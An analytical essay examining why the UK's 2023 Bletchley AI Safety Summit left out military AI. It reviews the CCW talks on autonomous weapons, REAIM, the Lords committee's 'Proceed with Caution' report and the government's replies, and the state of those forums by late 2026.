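The REAIM summit in The Hague had a much broader scope than the CCW group, which its Dutch hosts wanted it to complement. They wanted to discuss every military use of AI, including command, logistics and personnel management. About 2,500 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society, compared with around 200 at a typical CCW group meeting. But REAIM could not make rules, and according to Boulanin the organisers listed governments as endorsers of its call to action unless they opted out. The main practical proposal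 was a global commission on military AI, which still had no announced members or work programme at the end of the year.

The political declaration that the United States presented there had no legal force either. Lord Stevens of Birmingham told the Lords that more than 50 countries, including the UK and France but not Russia or China, had endorsed it by April 2024 (Hansard, 2024).

The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) describes two smaller bodies made up of allies and partners. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on managing risk. The AI Partnership for Defense, which the UK helped to found, had 16 "likeminded" members, including the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Israel. These bodies could help friendly armed forces work in similar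 ways, but they could not produce agreements with Russia or China.

The UN Security Council first discussed AI on 18 July 2023, at a meeting the UK called and chaired as that month's president. Most of the discussion concerned the misuse of generative AI, but speakers also raised military risks, including the danger that AI in nuclear command systems could disrupt global stability. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI risks at all and said that military AI belonged in the CCW in Geneva. The British government had therefore chaired a meeting on both civilian and military AI less than four months before Bletchley.

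The many existing forums still left gaps. SIPRI (2025) found that no governance framework dealt solely with AI in nuclear forces, and that governments had discussed the subject only as part of wider work on AI or nuclear weapons. A summit about catastrophic risks could have discussed it without duplicating much of that work.

### Browne's question and Cartlidge's answer

On 6 September 2023, the day before he gave evidence to the Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, Cartlidge told it in a letter that the UK was "a leading voice" on the safe use of AI in defence. He named the CCW expert group and NATO as places where the UK promoted its approach. Lord Browne quoted the letter to him at Question 181 of the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

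Browne said that the CCW talks had stalled and that Russia was using the consensus rule as a veto. He said that more than 90 countries now favoured a legally binding agreement, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had used the UK's Security Council meeting to call for one by 2026. Browne asked what the UK planned to do in the UN General Assembly that autumn, and whether it would build on the Security Council meeting by making autonomous weapons a major part of the AI summit.

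Cartlidge defended the CCW as "an effective forum", arguing that international law has to rest on consensus. He accepted that Russia made this difficult but thought the talks had made a lot of progress, and cited a joint statement that the UK and 70 other countries had signed in October 2022. He said the UK had many places to discuss these matters, "from the Five Eyes to UNESCO and NATO". The Five Eyes are the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. He did not say what the UK would do in the General Assembly.

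Cartlidge came closer than any other minister to making the forums argument when he answered a question about the summit by listing other places where the UK was discussing autonomous weapons. But he had already told the committee that the summit would exclude defence, and he may have only been answering the part of the question he had prepared for.

Camrose had pointed to the MOD's own AI strategy in a July 2023 reply. That argument concerns which British department was responsible and has little bearing on whether the international forums were adequate.

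Later in the session, Clement-Jones said that the MOD had ethical principles for AI but seemed very reluctant to put them into a wider international agreement. Cartlidge talked about Ukraine and Sweden, and Clement-Jones told him that he had not answered the question. Lincoln said that the UK was promoting its principles through NATO, the Five Eyes and the summit in The Hague. Neither witness mentioned that, four months earlier in Geneva, the UK had argued against writing similar principles into the CCW group's report.

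### "Proceed with Caution"

The Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, a month after Bletchley. The government had promised to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with AI in defence. The committee said in the report's press release, *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*, that this aspiration had "not lived up to reality".

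The committee wanted governments to quickly agree an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, including a ban on any that could not comply with humanitarian law. It thought the UK should lead this effort because the UK wanted to promote safe AI around the world, and should also lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The committee praised the Bletchley Declaration as a start and encouraged the government to apply the declaration's principles to defence.

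Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, opened the Lords debate on the report on 19 April 2024. His first of four priorities was for the government to lead by example in regulating autonomous weapons. The AI Safety Summit was "a welcome initiative", he said, "but it did not cover defence". He cited reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in Gaza as evidence that an international agreement was urgent.

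Lisvane did not say that the summit should have covered defence, but the criticism is easy to infer from his speech. The UK had gathered governments and AI companies to show leadership on AI safety, but had left out an area where AI might already be causing deaths. Pointing to the CCW group is a poor answer to this criticism if the group cannot agree on anything important.

The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, replied for the government without mentioning the summit. He said the CCW group was the most appropriate forum, and that a swift agreement on autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries". In his view, states that ignored international law could use such an agreement to hold back those that obeyed it.

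Some peers thought the committee was asking for too much. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, one of its members, was certain that governments would not agree to tighten humanitarian law. Earl Attlee gave the example of Ukraine, where both sides jam the signals that control drones. He argued that an army fighting for survival would have to use any drones it had that could find and attack targets without a signal, unless a treaty prevented it. Attlee thought such a treaty would be hard to negotiate even if governments gave it high priority, a difficulty that a short session at Bletchley would not have removed.

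Drone Wars UK, a civil society group, criticised the choice of forums. *Proceed in Harmony*, its commentary on the government's response to the committee, noted that most of the initiatives the MOD listed involved NATO, the Five Eyes or other American allies. The group argued that persuading people who already agree with you "takes little effort" and that real change would require talking to those who do not. It concluded that the UK had "clearly made no effort" to do so.

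The criticism that existing forums include only allies and partners is fair for the NATO board, the AI Partnership for Defense and the Five Eyes. It goes too far as a claim about all of them, because Russia and China take part in the CCW talks, China attended the meeting in The Hague, and the UK had itself brought AI before the Security Council. But where the criticism is fair, it makes the exclusion of military AI from Bletchley look worse. The UK controlled the summit and China attended, so the summit was a chance to raise the subject with a government outside those alliances.

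### The government's answer

In its formal response, published in February 2024, the government argued that existing humanitarian law was enough because the law applies to any weapon, whatever the technology, and already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. It called the CCW group "the most appropriate international forum" for negotiations. To show that the UK was active there, the Ministry of Defence cited draft articles that the UK had co-sponsored in March 2023 and a joint statement with 51 other states that May.

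The government said the Bletchley Declaration's principles were "well aligned" with its approach to AI in defence, since both called for AI that was human-centric, trustworthy, safe and responsible. It promised to examine how to apply the principles more explicitly when it updated its defence AI policy. In the same paragraph, it mentioned its work in the CCW group and REAIM, but did not say that this work was why the summit had left defence out.

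If the same principles suited both military and civilian AI, it is harder to argue that the two were too different to discuss at the same meeting. The organisers could have held a session on how armed forces should apply those principles. The government could reply that this was unnecessary because the MOD already had suitable principles, but companies and civilian regulators also had principles and were still invited to discuss them.

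The government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, one of the committee's main requests. The committee had proposed to call a system "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.

The MOD had political and technical objections to an official definition. Its political objection was that people in the debate tended to treat any such definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The MOD regarded this as a threat to British defence interests, especially with Russia at war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to use legal agreements to constrain British research while continuing their own.

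The technical objection was that the proposed definition depended on what a weapon could do and ignored the controls on it. The Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships, for example, can find and fire at incoming threats by itself once the crew switch it on. Cartlidge told the committee that it was not fully autonomous, because a commander decides when the situation justifies switching it on and people have set strict limits on what it may attack. Under the committee's wording it arguably would be fully autonomous, so a ban using that wording might cover a defensive weapon that the Navy relies on.

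This objection has some force, but it is a reason to write a better definition. Browne complained in the April debate that the UK could hardly help to regulate weapons that it would not define even provisionally. He also cited a warning from Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, a witness to the committee, that vague terms allow unscrupulous states to develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. The government had been willing to use a definition when it suited, though the MOD did not want to commit itself to one. At Question 184, Cartlidge read out the American definition, which the UK and the United States had included in a joint submission to the UN earlier that year.

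Drone Wars called the fear of a treaty "the real reason" for the refusal, but the MOD had given that reason openly in its response.

### Freedom of action as a motive

In the same passage, the MOD said the UK had to keep "the freedom of action" to develop legal and responsible defensive capabilities. The MOD was writing about definitions and treaties, three months after the summit. No known document or official statement gives this as the reason ministers kept military AI out of Bletchley, though one could infer it.

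Some circumstantial evidence supports the critics' view, including Jones's remark in UKTN about the UK blocking the UN talks. A summit session on autonomous weapons would have let treaty supporters press the British hosts in front of the world's media, whereas in the CCW group the UK could block any text it disliked.

The UK's conduct at the UN in New York supports the same conclusion. On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so no single state could have blocked it. The UK voted in favour, but Boulanin reports that Britain, the US and France supported the resolution on condition that it named the CCW group as the main forum. He reads their votes more generously, as an admission that the stakes were too high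 to rely on the CCW alone.

The vote also gives the summit's organisers a practical defence. India voted against the resolution, and China, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained. All five had representatives at Bletchley. A session on autonomous weapons would have brought an ongoing UN dispute into a meeting meant to produce agreement.

A non-binding communiqué could not have stopped the UK from developing any weapon. The UK also took AI to the Security Council, joined the call to action in The Hague and endorsed the American declaration, which a government that wanted to avoid the subject would hardly have done. It seems more likely that the UK was willing to discuss military AI but wanted to choose the forum, and preferred forums where nobody could impose new rules on it.

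### What the forums had produced by late 2026

Three weeks after Bletchley, the CCW states gave the expert group a new mandate to work out "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe constructive talks in 2025 and growing support for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". States still disagreed about whether existing law already required such control and whether the word "lethal" should stay in the description of the weapons. In September 2025, 42 of them, including France and Germany but not the UK, said they were ready to move towards negotiations.

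The mandate ended with a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, with a deadline of 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the work is to finish by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Because the instrument requires consensus, any one government can still block it.

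REAIM has produced an action plan but no binding rules, and its third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. The UN General Assembly also agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI the following year.

Browne's doubts about the CCW in September 2023 have proved much better founded than Cartlidge's confidence in it. But Bletchley would not necessarily have achieved more. Russia's absence would have removed one obstacle, but the United States was there and also resisted binding rules in Geneva. A session on military AI could realistically have produced, at most, a discussion between governments and the leading AI companies about what armed forces might do with frontier models. The CCW group, which deals only with weapons, was not set up to have that discussion.
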